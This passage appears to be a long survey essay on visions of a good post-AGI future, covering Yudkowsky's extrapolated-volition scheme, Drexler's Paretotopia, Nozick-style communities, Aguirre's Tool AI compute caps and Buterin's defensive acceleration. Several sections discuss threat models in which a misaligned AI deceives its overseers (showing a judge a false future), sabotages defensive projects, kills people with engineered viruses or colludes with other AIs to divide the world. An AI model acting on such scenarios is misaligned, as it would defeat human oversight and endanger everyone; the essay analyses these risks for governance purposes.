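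The AI would then act where many people's volitions agreed clearly and strongly, without strong opposition. It would weigh the strength and clarity of a preference as well as the number of people who held it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%.

The system Yudkowsky proposed would need much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thought this might be a bad reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have. He preferred a small set of rules that people could learn and understand to an AI that managed every detail of their lives. He guessed that people would want the system to give civilisation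 "emergency first aid" and leave the rest to them. As people became wiser, their actual votes would count for more.

All this was meant only as a start, because the system could replace itself with whatever people would prefer. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost immediately. His complaint in the essay is narrower. He had confused a procedure for choosing a future with a description of a nice future to live in, and he decided that the extra caution about saying "yes" belonged mainly to the description. When the system chose its successor, a strong enough agreement might win without any compromise with those who disagreed. He feared that otherwise the programmers' first attempt would be too hard to replace. But choosing a successor could be the system's most important decision, and his bias towards inaction is least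 certain to apply there.

### An off switch but no steering wheel

Yudkowsky included several safeguards. If people's volitions were too chaotic to predict, the system would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. If it found that humanity didn't want anything coherent, it would have to report that instead of forcing an answer.

The programmers might also appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the system started and answer only yes or no. The programmers could cancel the project at any time before the final decision to start, but they couldn't adjust the result to suit themselves. If an attempt failed, Yudkowsky would allow them perhaps three tries with different definitions of what people want, because with many more they could keep trying definitions until one gave the answer they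 liked.

The judge would have a very difficult job. Yudkowsky compares the judge to someone from 1800 who is shown the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists then would have recoiled from interracial marriage, so their horror would have been a poor guide to whether the future was bad. Approving only of familiar futures would block moral progress, but a judge who had learned to ignore their horror might approve a disaster.

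### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky would include everyone alive, and he defends this by imagining that members of al-Qaeda are building the AI. He couldn't expect them to adopt his values, but he could ask them to doubt their own wisdom and consult all of humanity. Since he would want them to follow this advice, he thinks he should follow it too.

This is a good argument for treating human groups equally, but a much weaker one for treating animals or digital minds equally. The system would consult people alive today, who could later decide to give chimpanzees a say. Until then, chimpanzees would depend on how much people turned out to care about them. Including digital minds from the start would cause a problem, because whoever could make the most copies would get the most votes.

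Humans could be at risk as well. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20% of people turn out to be kind, even after all the improvements. The other 80% might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, or they might exclude the kind minority altogether. He accepts that this is "a real possibility", but he refuses to build in a bill of rights because he says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He relies on the Last Judge to stop the worst outcomes. The protection of minorities could therefore depend on one person's answer, which is odd for a scheme designed to give nobody special power.

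An alternative is to give each person an AI that works out their considered wishes, and let these AI representatives bargain. Yudkowsky objects that the programmers would then have to get the rules for settling conflicts right the first time, whereas a collective system could still switch to an individual one. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* adds that separate representatives have no built-in way to catch a moral mistake that everyone is making. But a single system would impose its own mistakes on everybody.

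### Whether the wishes would agree

Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes are partly about facts and would shrink if both sides knew the truth. He also thinks hatreds tend to cancel out while kindness adds up. If Catholics in Belfast hate Protestants and Protestants hate Catholics, their wishes conflict, but the wishes of people who love both groups reinforce each other.

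The argument about hatred is persuasive, but kind people can disagree too. One may think the best life is full of pleasure, while another thinks it consists of devotion to God, and thinking longer might make each more certain. The result could also depend on how the programmers first defined "what people want". Yudkowsky accepts that different definitions might lead to different endpoints, each of which would seem best by its own standard, and he isn't very worried as long as all of them are good places to live.

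His proposal doesn't need people to agree about everything. If they agreed on preventing plagues but disagreed about what to do with the galaxies, the system would prevent plagues and leave the galaxies alone. This would be valuable, but people would still have to answer most of the questions in *Deep Utopia* themselves, perhaps over a "long reflection" in which they put off permanent choices until they had thought much harder about them.

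### Whether anyone could check the answer

Nobody can wait to check a prediction of what humanity would want after centuries of moral growth. The programmers checking the system's work would understand less than the system does. Simulating people in enough detail might create conscious beings, and Yudkowsky worries that avoiding this could bias the results. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that the safeguards also assume people could detect a failure. If the AI had a different goal, it could show the Last Judge an appealing future and then build another. The judge's approval is useful only if the AI is already honest, which is a large part of what the judge is supposed to check.

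Shutting down safely isn't enough either if somebody else carries on. *SIAI CV critique*, an early response to the proposal, asks what would stop other people from creating superintelligence by different methods after Yudkowsky's system had declined to. Yudkowsky writes that the programmers can always say no and leave humanity "no worse off than before". That is true if they are the only ones close to success. Today several companies are within months of one another, so a careful project that switched off its own system might only let a less careful one finish first.

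### An aim without a route

Bostrom doesn't deal with any of this in *Deep Utopia*, because he supposes that people develop superintelligence "safely and ethically" and use it well. He had made the same choice in 2008, when the writer of his letter offered "no blueprint for Utopia, no timetable or roadmap". A philosopher may reasonably study a good outcome without asking how to reach it, but the book then gives no reason to expect that people will reach it. Hanson thinks it quite unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, at peace and in control for long in a world of far more capable minds. Bostrom is also concerned about how people will handle the transition. On his home page, he writes that superintelligence is "presumably not very far off" and complains that people mostly wasted the years since his 2014 book, when they could have been preparing for it.

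"This says what I currently want", Yudkowsky wrote of his essay. "It doesn't say how to do it." He thought the hard part was designing a framework for an AI's goals that wouldn't automatically wipe out humanity. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Until someone solved that problem, he argued, it wouldn't matter what the designers wanted. He charged members of a mailing list $10 for 48 hours of arguing about what his system would decide, because he thought such arguments distracted people from the technical work.

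In 2004, Yudkowsky argued that it was hopeless to give a machine a list of moral principles, because it would lack the human emotions people use to interpret them. That argument looks weaker now, since today's language models usually interpret such principles much as a person would. But a model can understand what people want without having the same goals, and Yudkowsky has become more pessimistic about giving AI the right goals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, because developers can't choose or inspect the goals that training produces. If they are right, a company with a perfect definition of what humanity wants would still have no way to make its AI pursue it.

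## Paretotopia and the idea that abundance makes cooperation pay

Yudkowsky's system would act on whatever wishes people turned out to share. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people could get along with far fewer wishes in common. If AI multiplied the world's wealth many times over, people with opposing aims could each have most of what they want, and they would risk far more by fighting over shares than they could win. He calls such a future "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

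In his London talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) said he wanted policies that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party and billionaires could all accept, and that would also make the rural poor well off.

### A share of a thousand

Drexler starts with two parties who divide one unit of wealth between them. Suppose each has half. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other is left with 0.15 units, less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold and one party takes 90%, the other still has 100 units, 200 times what it had.

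He also assumes that wealth has diminishing returns. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Going from half a unit to 500 units is worth 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), while going from 500 to 900 adds only 0.6.

Suppose two parties are deciding whether to fight. Each has 1 unit today, and AI could raise the total to 1,000. If they stay at peace, each gets 500. If they fight, the winner gets all 1,000 and the loser is left with 1, and the stronger party has a 60% chance of winning.

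| How the stronger party values wealth | Peace | Fight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logarithmic utility | ln 500 ≈ 6.2 | 0.6 × ln 1,000 + 0.4 × ln 1 ≈ 4.1 |
| Linear utility | 500 | 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 1 ≈ 600 |

If the party's utility is logarithmic, peace is much better for it, even though it would probably win a fight. If its utility is linear, so that each extra unit is worth as much as the last, it should fight.

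The same calculations give the smallest share that a party would accept in peace. If its utility is logarithmic and its chance of winning is *p*, that share is 1,000 to the power *p*.

| Chance of winning | Smallest acceptable share, logarithmic | Smallest acceptable share, linear |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 32 | 500 |
| 60% | 63 | 600 |
| 90% | 501 | 900 |
| 95% | 708 | 950 |
| 99% | 933 | 990 |

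In the example, the stronger party would settle for 63 units and the weaker one, with its 40% chance of winning, for 16. That leaves more than 900 units to bargain over, so they could misjudge each other badly and still make a deal. Two parties that valued every unit equally would demand 600 and 400, leaving nothing to bargain over. They could still make peace if a fight would destroy some of the wealth, but not if both were overconfident. If each thought it had a 60% chance of winning, they would together demand 1,200 of the 1,000 units.

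Drexler's case for cooperation is weaker if the loser of a fight can also expect to get rich, because fighting is then less frightening. He points out that one party could take a large share of a thousandfold increase and "everyone would still be way ahead". Suppose the winner of a fight gets 900 and the loser 100, while peace gives each party 500. Even with logarithmic utility, a party with an 80% chance of winning has an expected utility of 6.4 from fighting and 6.2 from peace.

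The timing of the growth also matters. With logarithmic utility, raising one's share from 50% to 90% adds 0.6 to utility whether the total is 1 unit or 1,000. Under abundance, that 0.6 is small only compared with the enormous gain from growth that a fight would put at risk. In a 2024 essay, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler accepts that his argument in effect requires a single decision about the whole expansion. If wealth grows by a few percent a year and leaders plan a few years ahead, they will keep comparing a small gain from growth with a larger gain from taking more of the total.

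### Unbounded aims and status

Some actors have unbounded aims, so their utility is nearly linear, meaning that each extra unit of resources is about as useful to them as the first. A utilitarian who wants as many happy minds as possible is one example, and a misaligned AI that wants as many computers as possible might be another.

Abundance could make these aims more common. A person may have ordinary wants, such as a house and good food, along with one expensive wish that no amount of money would satisfy. While the person is poor, the ordinary wants come first. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that once such people are very rich and have met their ordinary wants, they may value further wealth linearly. Great wealth could therefore remove the diminishing returns that Drexler's argument relies on.

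One reply is that unbounded actors, who always want more, also lose by fighting and can trade instead, and that everyone else can restrain them as long as they are few. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* argues that this is only partly right. Trade works while there are spare resources, but an unbounded actor will eventually want the space where other people live.

Unbounded actors can also gain by jointly funding something they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives an example in which everyone most wants simulations of themselves, but also values a common good a thousandth as much. If they pool their resources, each gets a million times as much of the common good, which leaves them a thousand times better off. This gain depends on their having such a good in common and on nobody secretly keeping their money for simulations.

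Rivalry over status causes a similar problem. If a party cares only about its share of the total, peace gives it 0.5 and the fight in the example gives it about 0.6, however large the total becomes. Drexler answers that AI could end poverty without changing anyone's rank. Billionaires would "remain on top, and build starships", while the poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy people who want to stay on top, but not people who want to raise their rank.

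*Stratified Utopia*, an essay about dividing the universe, adds that status contests waste resources, since two rivals can both spend heavily and still end up in the same order. Both would gain from a limit on spending, but a limit tends to preserve the order, so whoever is behind has less reason to agree to it. Drexler himself calls the desire for power over others "problematic". This desire may be the most important exception, because governments that compete over AI want safety from one another at least as much as they want wealth.

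### Agents that bargain

Parties who would all gain from a deal may still fail to make one, because they have to find each other, agree on terms and make sure everyone complies. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if this took no money or effort, a factory and its neighbours could settle a dispute about smoke without any regulation. In practice it takes a lot of both, so governments make general rules instead.

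Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, suggests that personal AI agents could bring these costs close to zero. (He works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) Suppose a child on your street has asthma. Your agent could quote diesel lorries a high price for driving past, and each lorry's agent would pay it or choose another route. If a factory's owner wanted to pollute a poor district, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a joint price. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" the costs of coordination.

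Lower costs give people new opportunities to obstruct. If a developer needs every homeowner's consent, one of them can hold out for an absurd price. Krier suggests taxing people on the price they name, so someone who tries to block a building by claiming their house is worth $10 million would pay tax on that amount.

Bargaining also starts from the rights people already have. If the factory has a right to pollute, its neighbours must pay it to stop. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory must pay them for permission to pollute. Both arrangements can be efficient, but they make different people richer. Krier would start from existing law and change it democratically. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* notes that the rich usually gain most from trade, but suggests this may be acceptable if everyone's wealth is growing very fast. That is a reasonable answer to concerns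 about living standards, but less reassuring about power, since the people who start ahead could use their lead to write the rules.

Krier admits that no agent can make a deal with a government fully credible, because no outside court can punish a ruler who breaks it. He hopes that public records of every bargain would make seizures and bribery politically costly. Such records would help where people can vote a government out or refuse to work for it. He also leaves it to the state to prevent engineered pandemics and similar disasters, since nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a plague.

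Drexler's argument also requires defence to be easier than attack, or a party that kept its promises would be an easy target. He thinks this is possible even between very unequal parties, through defensive technology and inspections that reveal only what the other side needs to know. In *Security without dystopia* (2024), he calls such limited disclosure "structured transparency". It could reassure a country that its neighbour's new weapons were defensive. This is hard to tell today, and the uncertainty often starts arms races.

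### Many communities and a right to leave

People who agree not to fight still have to decide how to live, but one popular answer is that they needn't decide together. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) listed about forty people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and "you, and your parents", and asked whether one kind of life could be best for them all. He found that impossible to believe, so his utopia is a framework for many communities.

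Nozick also gave an argument for people who do believe in a single best society. He argued that people are too complicated for a planner to be likely to succeed in designing it in advance. He thought a better way to find it was a "filter", in which people try out many communities and abandon the bad ones, while new communities learn from those that survive. People can also retry a rejected idea if conditions change.

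The communities don't have to be liberal. As the Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) explains, one could be a kibbutz and another could put a particular form of worship at the centre of public life, as long as nobody forces people to join or stay. Nozick thought this required only a minimal state that protects people's rights.

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes such a world in more detail. A wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group that wants to found a colony. Conservative Christians, feminists and extreme capitalists each get an island. A common government, UniGov, has an army to stop them invading one another.

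UniGov soon takes on more duties. It has to stop one island's pollution from harming the others and keep unwanted television out of communities that have banned it. If a Christian couple's daughter is an atheist and a lesbian, UniGov must fly her out for free and punish anyone who tries to stop her from leaving. A child may not know that leaving is possible, so UniGov also regulates child-rearing and sends a teacher to every community. It taxes people who raise their children on an island with expensive schools and then move somewhere cheaper.

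Alexander doubts that a right to leave would change much by itself. Americans can easily move to a state with different laws, but few do so for political reasons, because they have friends, families and jobs where they are. AI could make moving cheaper and jobs less important, but people would still have to leave their friends behind.

He also hopes that the threat of leaving would restrain oppressors. Factory owners who lost their workers to a better community would have to offer better conditions. This threat works because owners depend on workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that dependence. If machines run the factories, a community can lose half its people and be no poorer, so its rulers have little reason to improve conditions. People could still escape by leaving if another community would take them, which Alexander's UniGov guarantees by admitting anyone to its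 capital.

### Who guards the exit

The right to leave needs a guard that nobody can leave, strong enough to overrule any community that locks its gates.

The philosopher Chandran Kukathas argues that a state with this job would never be merely a framework. It would have to raise taxes, which might ruin communities that produce little surplus, and decide how easy it should be to leave. It would also have its own interests and the force to pursue them. In *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Friedman replies that Nozick was describing what a just state would be like, not predicting how real states behave. This is a fair defence of Nozick, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to build the framework.

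AI would make the guard's job larger. A community could create digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives are going. That community would pass Nozick's filter because nobody would leave it. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that to prevent this, the guard would have to control what kinds of minds people may create, and somebody would have to decide which kinds are acceptable.

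Abundance does little to restrain the guard. In the earlier example, a party with a 99% chance of winning a fight would want at least 933 of the 1,000 units to keep the peace, even with logarithmic utility. Alexander has every community contribute to UniGov's army and imagines them all as patriotic supporters of the system that protects their differences. If each community kept command of its own contingent, UniGov would find it harder to become a tyrant, but also harder to act against a powerful community with several allies.

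### Dividing up space

If communities want very different things, distance might separate them better than a guard could. *Stratified Utopia* distinguishes everyday values, such as family, parties and holy places, from "exotic" ones, such as creating as much well-being as possible. Everyday values mostly concern Earth and the near future, and hardly depend on the size of the universe. Exotic values take enormous resources to fulfill, but those resources can be anywhere. So people with everyday values could keep the region around Earth while people with exotic values took the distant galaxies, and both could get about 99% of what they want.

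The second group would give up very little. *Convergence and Compromise* imagines reserving the whole Milky Way for a common-sense utopia and leaving all the other galaxies to utilitarians. According to one model of how alien civilisations spread, cited in *Stratified Utopia*, humanity might end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. One galaxy would then be at most 0.001% of the total.

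The division could come about through a market, a negotiation or even a dictator who held both kinds of values. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues more generally that two groups usually do better by compromising than by fighting for total control, unless their values are complete opposites.

Still, *Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of something like this division at only about 5%. People with one kind of value might be too powerful to need a compromise. People with everyday values might also tell their AI systems to make as much money as possible, and so compete for distant galaxies they have no use for. If two groups have unbounded aims that conflict, both will want the same galaxies, so dividing space by distance can't satisfy them both. Some goods near home are also hard to divide, such as a holy site claimed by two religions. The standard proposal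 is a lottery, but it isn't clear who would run it or make the loser accept the result.

### The last scramble

Drexler's argument is weakest for the years before abundance arrives. AI would already be powerful, but nobody would have agreed on how to share what it produces, and whoever had a small lead might get nearly everything.

Suppose two countries can each race or hold back. If both hold back, they get 500 units each. If both race, each has a 50% chance of getting all 1,000 and otherwise keeps 1. If only one races, its chance of getting all 1,000 rises to 95%, and the other's falls to 5%. With logarithmic utility, a country's expected utility is 6.2 if both hold back, 3.5 if both race, 6.6 if it races alone, and 0.3 if it holds back alone. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Abundance makes an agreement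 more valuable, but it doesn't make it safe to hold back alone.

Even imperfect inspections could change this. If they caught a secret race early enough to cut its chance of success from 95% to 80%, racing alone would score 5.5, less than the 6.2 from restraint. Neither country would then want to be the first to cheat. But a country that expected the other to race anyway would still join in, so the two countries would need some reason to trust each other as well as inspections.

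In 2018 Drexler thought leaders wouldn't take the full prospect seriously until reality gave them "a hard shove", so he proposed preparing early. Unofficial talks could produce draft agreements based on more modest assumptions, such as cheap solar power and widespread automation. When the shock came, every government would have a plan ready and would know that the others had it too.

But believing in abundance may not be enough to make countries cooperate. Amodei expects AI to make the world vastly richer, but he still wants democracies to keep a military lead over China, because he fears what a dictatorship would do with powerful AI. The promise of a large share of the wealth won't reassure someone with that fear, so an agreement would also have to protect each side from being conquered later. Drexler has since turned to this problem in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. He argues that countries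 would be safer cooperating than betting on victory, given how uncertain AI's development and its effects in war are.

That uncertainty may also make a deal easier to reach now than later. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* discusses the idea that the United States and China could guarantee each other some minimum influence over the future while neither knows who will win. In the earlier example, a party with a 50% chance of winning would accept 32 units. If its chance rose to 95%, it would want at least 708, while its rival would accept less than 2. They could still make a deal, but the leader could dictate nearly all the terms.

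One commenter there proposes that the two countries go further and build a single superintelligence together, because two separate powers might threaten or fight each other as they expanded into space. This would end the rivalry, but everyone would live under one authority that nobody could leave.

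## Tool AI and defensive technology as a different route

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence, alone or with a rival, at least until people know how to control it. He wants "Tool AI", meaning powerful systems that people direct and can reliably stop. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, puts more weight on technologies that protect people, so that no AI, company or government could easily overpower everyone else.

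The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, turned these ideas into two scenarios, *AI Pathways*, in August 2025. They run to 2035, and Foresight presents them as plausible futures for people to criticise, not as predictions or endorsements. Aguirre and Buterin both contributed, so the scenarios don't independently support their ideas. The Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of an interview with the project's leader, Beatrice Erkers, describes both scenarios as alternatives to "the default race toward AGI".

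### Aguirre's test

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is better at its task than any expert but does nothing else. A self-driving car acts without supervision but only drives. GPT-4 could discuss almost anything, though below expert level and with little ability to act alone. Aguirre thinks systems that combine all three properties are the most dangerous, because they can replace a person outright. The rules he proposes are stricter for systems that combine more of the properties.

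| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk, and an off switch nobody can remove |
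| Above either limit on computing power | Forbidden | Forbidden |

(A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough.)

Tool AI can still be very capable. Engineers could combine several limited systems, with people checking what passes between them. Only the combined system would be both general and expert. Aguirre doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence, even if its makers had told it to obey. He compares this to a fern trying to run General Motors under a bylaw that requires the company to do what the fern wants.

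### Limits on computing power

Aguirre proposes capping the computing that goes into a model at 10²⁷ operations (additions or multiplications) and the computing used to run it at 10²⁰ operations per second. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the first cap is about 50 times that. A data centre running at the second cap would take nearly four months to reach the first.

The cap on running speed would stop an AI from thinking much faster than its supervisors. Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI model, needed roughly 10²⁰ operations per second to solve certain abstract puzzles as quickly as a person. Under the cap, such a system could run no faster than about human speed, far slower than the AIs in Amodei's "country of geniuses".

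A company might try to get around the training cap by using a huge model to train a small one. Aguirre would therefore count all the earlier computing that could have affected a model's output, including what was used to train the larger model.

Enforcement would rely on the most advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Aguirre wants large clusters of these chips to stop working unless they regularly receive permission from a remote "governor". The governor could also check a chip's location by timing its replies, because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a message within a thousandth of a second, it must be less than 150 kilometres away.

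These caps would become less effective as software improved. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing image-recognition programs needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most advanced AI improved at that rate, regulators would have to cut the training cap about a hundredfold in five years to hold capabilities steady. The new cap would be 10²⁵ operations, half of what GPT-4 used. Aguirre accepts that the caps may eventually stop working, and values them mainly as a way to gain time.

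### What people would give up

Aguirre thinks Tool AI could deliver almost everything people want from AGI. AlphaFold needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power that GPT-4 did, and biologists with better tools can do a great deal without an artificial biologist. He also expects Tool AI to be better for workers, because stopping short of full automation would preserve some of the wages and bargaining power that people lose in gradual disempowerment. He still expects many people to lose their jobs, and thinks governments would probably have to provide a basic income or a share in assets.

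He admits that cures for all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". He answers that humanity can wait and build AGI later, when it is safe, but can't undo a disaster. That is a good argument for humanity as a whole, but less comforting to someone who will die before the cure arrives. The delay would do less harm if clinical trials are the main limit on medical progress, as Amodei has sometimes suggested.

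### Competition and the agents already in use

An autonomous agent can often do more for its owner than a tool that waits for instructions, so competition favours agents. Aguirre wants to counter this by making developers of systems with all three properties pay for any harm those systems cause, even if the developers were careful. Executives could also be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers could avoid this "strict liability" by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. If an agent earned a company $10 million a year more than a tool but added $15 million in expected damages, the company would choose the tool.

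Liability works badly for the largest harms, though. A company worth $500 billion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, so it would bear at most 5% of the cost. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale disasters, which is why he also wants licences and caps. Liability also does nothing to restrain a foreign government.

The larger problem is that AI has advanced since Aguirre published the essay in March 2025. The best models now carry out long tasks on their own and work at expert level in many fields, so by his definitions they appear to have all three properties. His rules wouldn't automatically ban them, but their developers would have to either give guarantees that nobody can yet give or withdraw products that many businesses use. Aguirre warned that it is "exceedingly difficult" to roll back an AI system once people have deployed it.

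Developers could respond by making their agents ask a person to approve each important step. But Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so, and he concedes that a very general and capable model may be hard to keep passive. A short program that feeds a chatbot's answers back to it can turn the chatbot into an agent. A company can try to block such programs while it runs the model on its own computers, but not once it has published the model's weights, because anyone can then run a copy. So Tool AI in 2026 would require much more than deciding not to build something new.

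### Defensive acceleration

Buterin proposed "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, in a 2023 essay on techno-optimism. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others, and Buterin favours those that make it easier to protect people than to harm them, without giving more power to a central authority. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) describes the essay as combining ideas that people often think are in tension.

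In his follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin explains why he wants all of this at once. If everyone gets powerful technology but attack is easier than defence, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe until somebody gains power by offering protection and never gives it up. A central authority could prevent some attacks through total surveillance. One hypothetical scheme he cites would make everyone wear a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads sound and video for machines to examine. But the authority itself might be the danger. Slowing all technology would delay its benefits and, unless every country complied, reward those that cheated.

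Buterin agrees with Aguirre that companies today should build tools rather than highly autonomous agents, but he has a different long-term goal. He hopes brain–computer interfaces will gradually connect people more closely to AI, until superintelligence is a combination of machines and people.

### How better defence could stop a pandemic

An epidemic dies out if each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other person. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin guesses how far three defences could reduce this average. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps might divide it by 4. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they stay at home, might divide it by 3. Even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways might divide it by 1.5. Together, the three might divide it by 18.

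Suppose 100 people catch an engineered virus that each of them would normally pass to six others. If nobody becomes immune in the meantime, this is what happens after five rounds of infection:

| Defences | People infected by each case | New cases in the fifth round |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 6 | 777,600 |
| Clean air | 1.5 | 759 |
| Clean air and fast tests | 0.5 | 3 |
| All three | 0.33 | Fewer than 1 |
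| All three, at half coverage | 2.1 | 3,900 |

If all three defences were in place everywhere, the outbreak would end after about 150 cases, including the original 100. No single defence has to be perfect, and nobody has to identify the attacker. But if clean air reached only half the places where people infect one another, it would divide transmission by 1.6 instead of 4. If all three defences covered only half of those places, the epidemic would keep growing.

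Buterin estimates that these defences would cut transmission 10- to 20-fold, and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so stopping it would take a reduction near the top of his range.

In *d/acc*, Buterin describes how this might look in 2042. Scientists identify a new virus that might have been five times worse than Covid twenty years earlier. A day later, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it, and instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility are expected within weeks. Most people do nothing special, because filters already clean the air. About 60% wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and two months later the virus has gone.

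Suppose filters had already reduced the average number of people each case infects from 6 to 1.5. The 60% who followed the advice would then have to infect about 56% fewer people than before to bring the average below one. This seems achievable if the tests work, and it needs no lockdown.

### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with viruses that spread quietly until a chemical triggers them. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the AI astonishing new technology while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if one AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest AI can install filters and sensors in buildings. Machines that read all the genetic material in the air or in sewage could detect a new virus, perhaps before the chemical triggered it.

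He doesn't claim that people would win easily. His biological defences don't cover mosquito-sized drones or "mirror life", organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. But he thinks a good chance of partial failure could deter an AI that already has a lot to lose. If it expected to get 90% of what it wanted by keeping the peace, and nothing after a failed attack, attacking would make sense only if its chance of success were above 90%. Deterrence could still fail if an AI sees defences improving and attacks before they are ready.

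Defence on this scale also requires local security forces that the AI doesn't control, computers it can't hack, and people who still want to defend themselves. Buterin expects software security to favour defenders eventually, because developers can run a superhuman bug-finder on a program before releasing it. He also wants people to have loyal AI systems on their own devices to warn them of manipulation. He thinks it might be enough at first for politicians, officials and key programmers to have them.

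Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that in the race ending nobody knows how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The strongest AI systems would also design the defences. They could fund many impressive protective projects while neglecting the few that would stop a takeover, and people wouldn't agree that this was suspicious. In the comments, the researcher Tom Davidson suggests asking human experts for their own list of the 50 most promising defences. An excellent idea missing from the AI's projects would be evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubts that a company whose leaders already trusted the AI would act on such evidence.

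Kokotajlo fears that an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned one would lose, but Davidson thinks six months matters less if a takeover requires years of building factories and robots. Kokotajlo says he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead. The race in 2026 looks closer to that than to the race in his scenario, which supports Buterin's case. But at least one of those companies' AIs would still have to be aligned, since several misaligned AIs could agree to divide the world among themselves.

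Yudkowsky doubts that people would build the defences in time. He has asked why no one had already made an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots can encourage. Buterin's argument is a reason to think extinction less certain in a world with several strong and independent AI systems, but people still have to install the filters before the attack. Filters and secure software also wouldn't help much with gradual disempowerment, because they wouldn't make workers harder to replace.

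### Who should have access

Buterin worries that one company or country might get so far ahead that nobody could resist it, so he thinks it has become more dangerous to oppose "open-weights" AI, which anyone can download and run. Aguirre worries more about terrorists and criminals. He points out that users can strip the safety measures out of an open model, and wants strict limits on which models companies may publish.

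Both dangers are real, and the better policy depends on the technology. An ultraviolet lamp protects a school and is almost useless to a terrorist, so governments can spread it as widely as possible. A model that designs vaccines may also help someone design a virus. An attacker can use the model immediately, while defenders may need months to make and distribute a vaccine. Buterin's slogan, "armor the sheep", fits the lamp much better than the model. He also doesn't think publishing a model's weights justifies making the most advanced AI more capable.

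Kokotajlo accepts the concern about closed AI but objects to relying only on defensive technology. He says societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armour. Even a world with excellent filters would probably need someone to investigate people who order dangerous viruses.

### What governments would have to do

Aguirre's plan departs sharply from the default trajectory, in which companies compete to build the systems he wants to restrict. The US government would tell companies to stop any training run that might exceed his cap, then require chip makers to build in the controls and developers to register large runs. The United States and China would negotiate a treaty. An international agency would monitor compliance, and export controls would keep advanced chips from countries that refused to join.

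Parts of d/acc are closer to ordinary policy. Governments already require clean water and fire exits, and they could require clean indoor air too. The market won't supply enough clean air, because a building's owner pays for the filters while much of the benefit goes to people whom visitors would otherwise have infected. Private investors can help in some cases. 80,000 Hours, introducing its interview with Buterin, advertised a programme that paid founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in their companies. A vaccine recipe that anyone may copy is harder to profit from, so Buterin wants new ways to fund such work. He also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give laboratories and data centres a reason to improve their security.

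If superintelligence might be only about five years away and liability seemed too weak, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, and all the chips would stop if any signature were missing.

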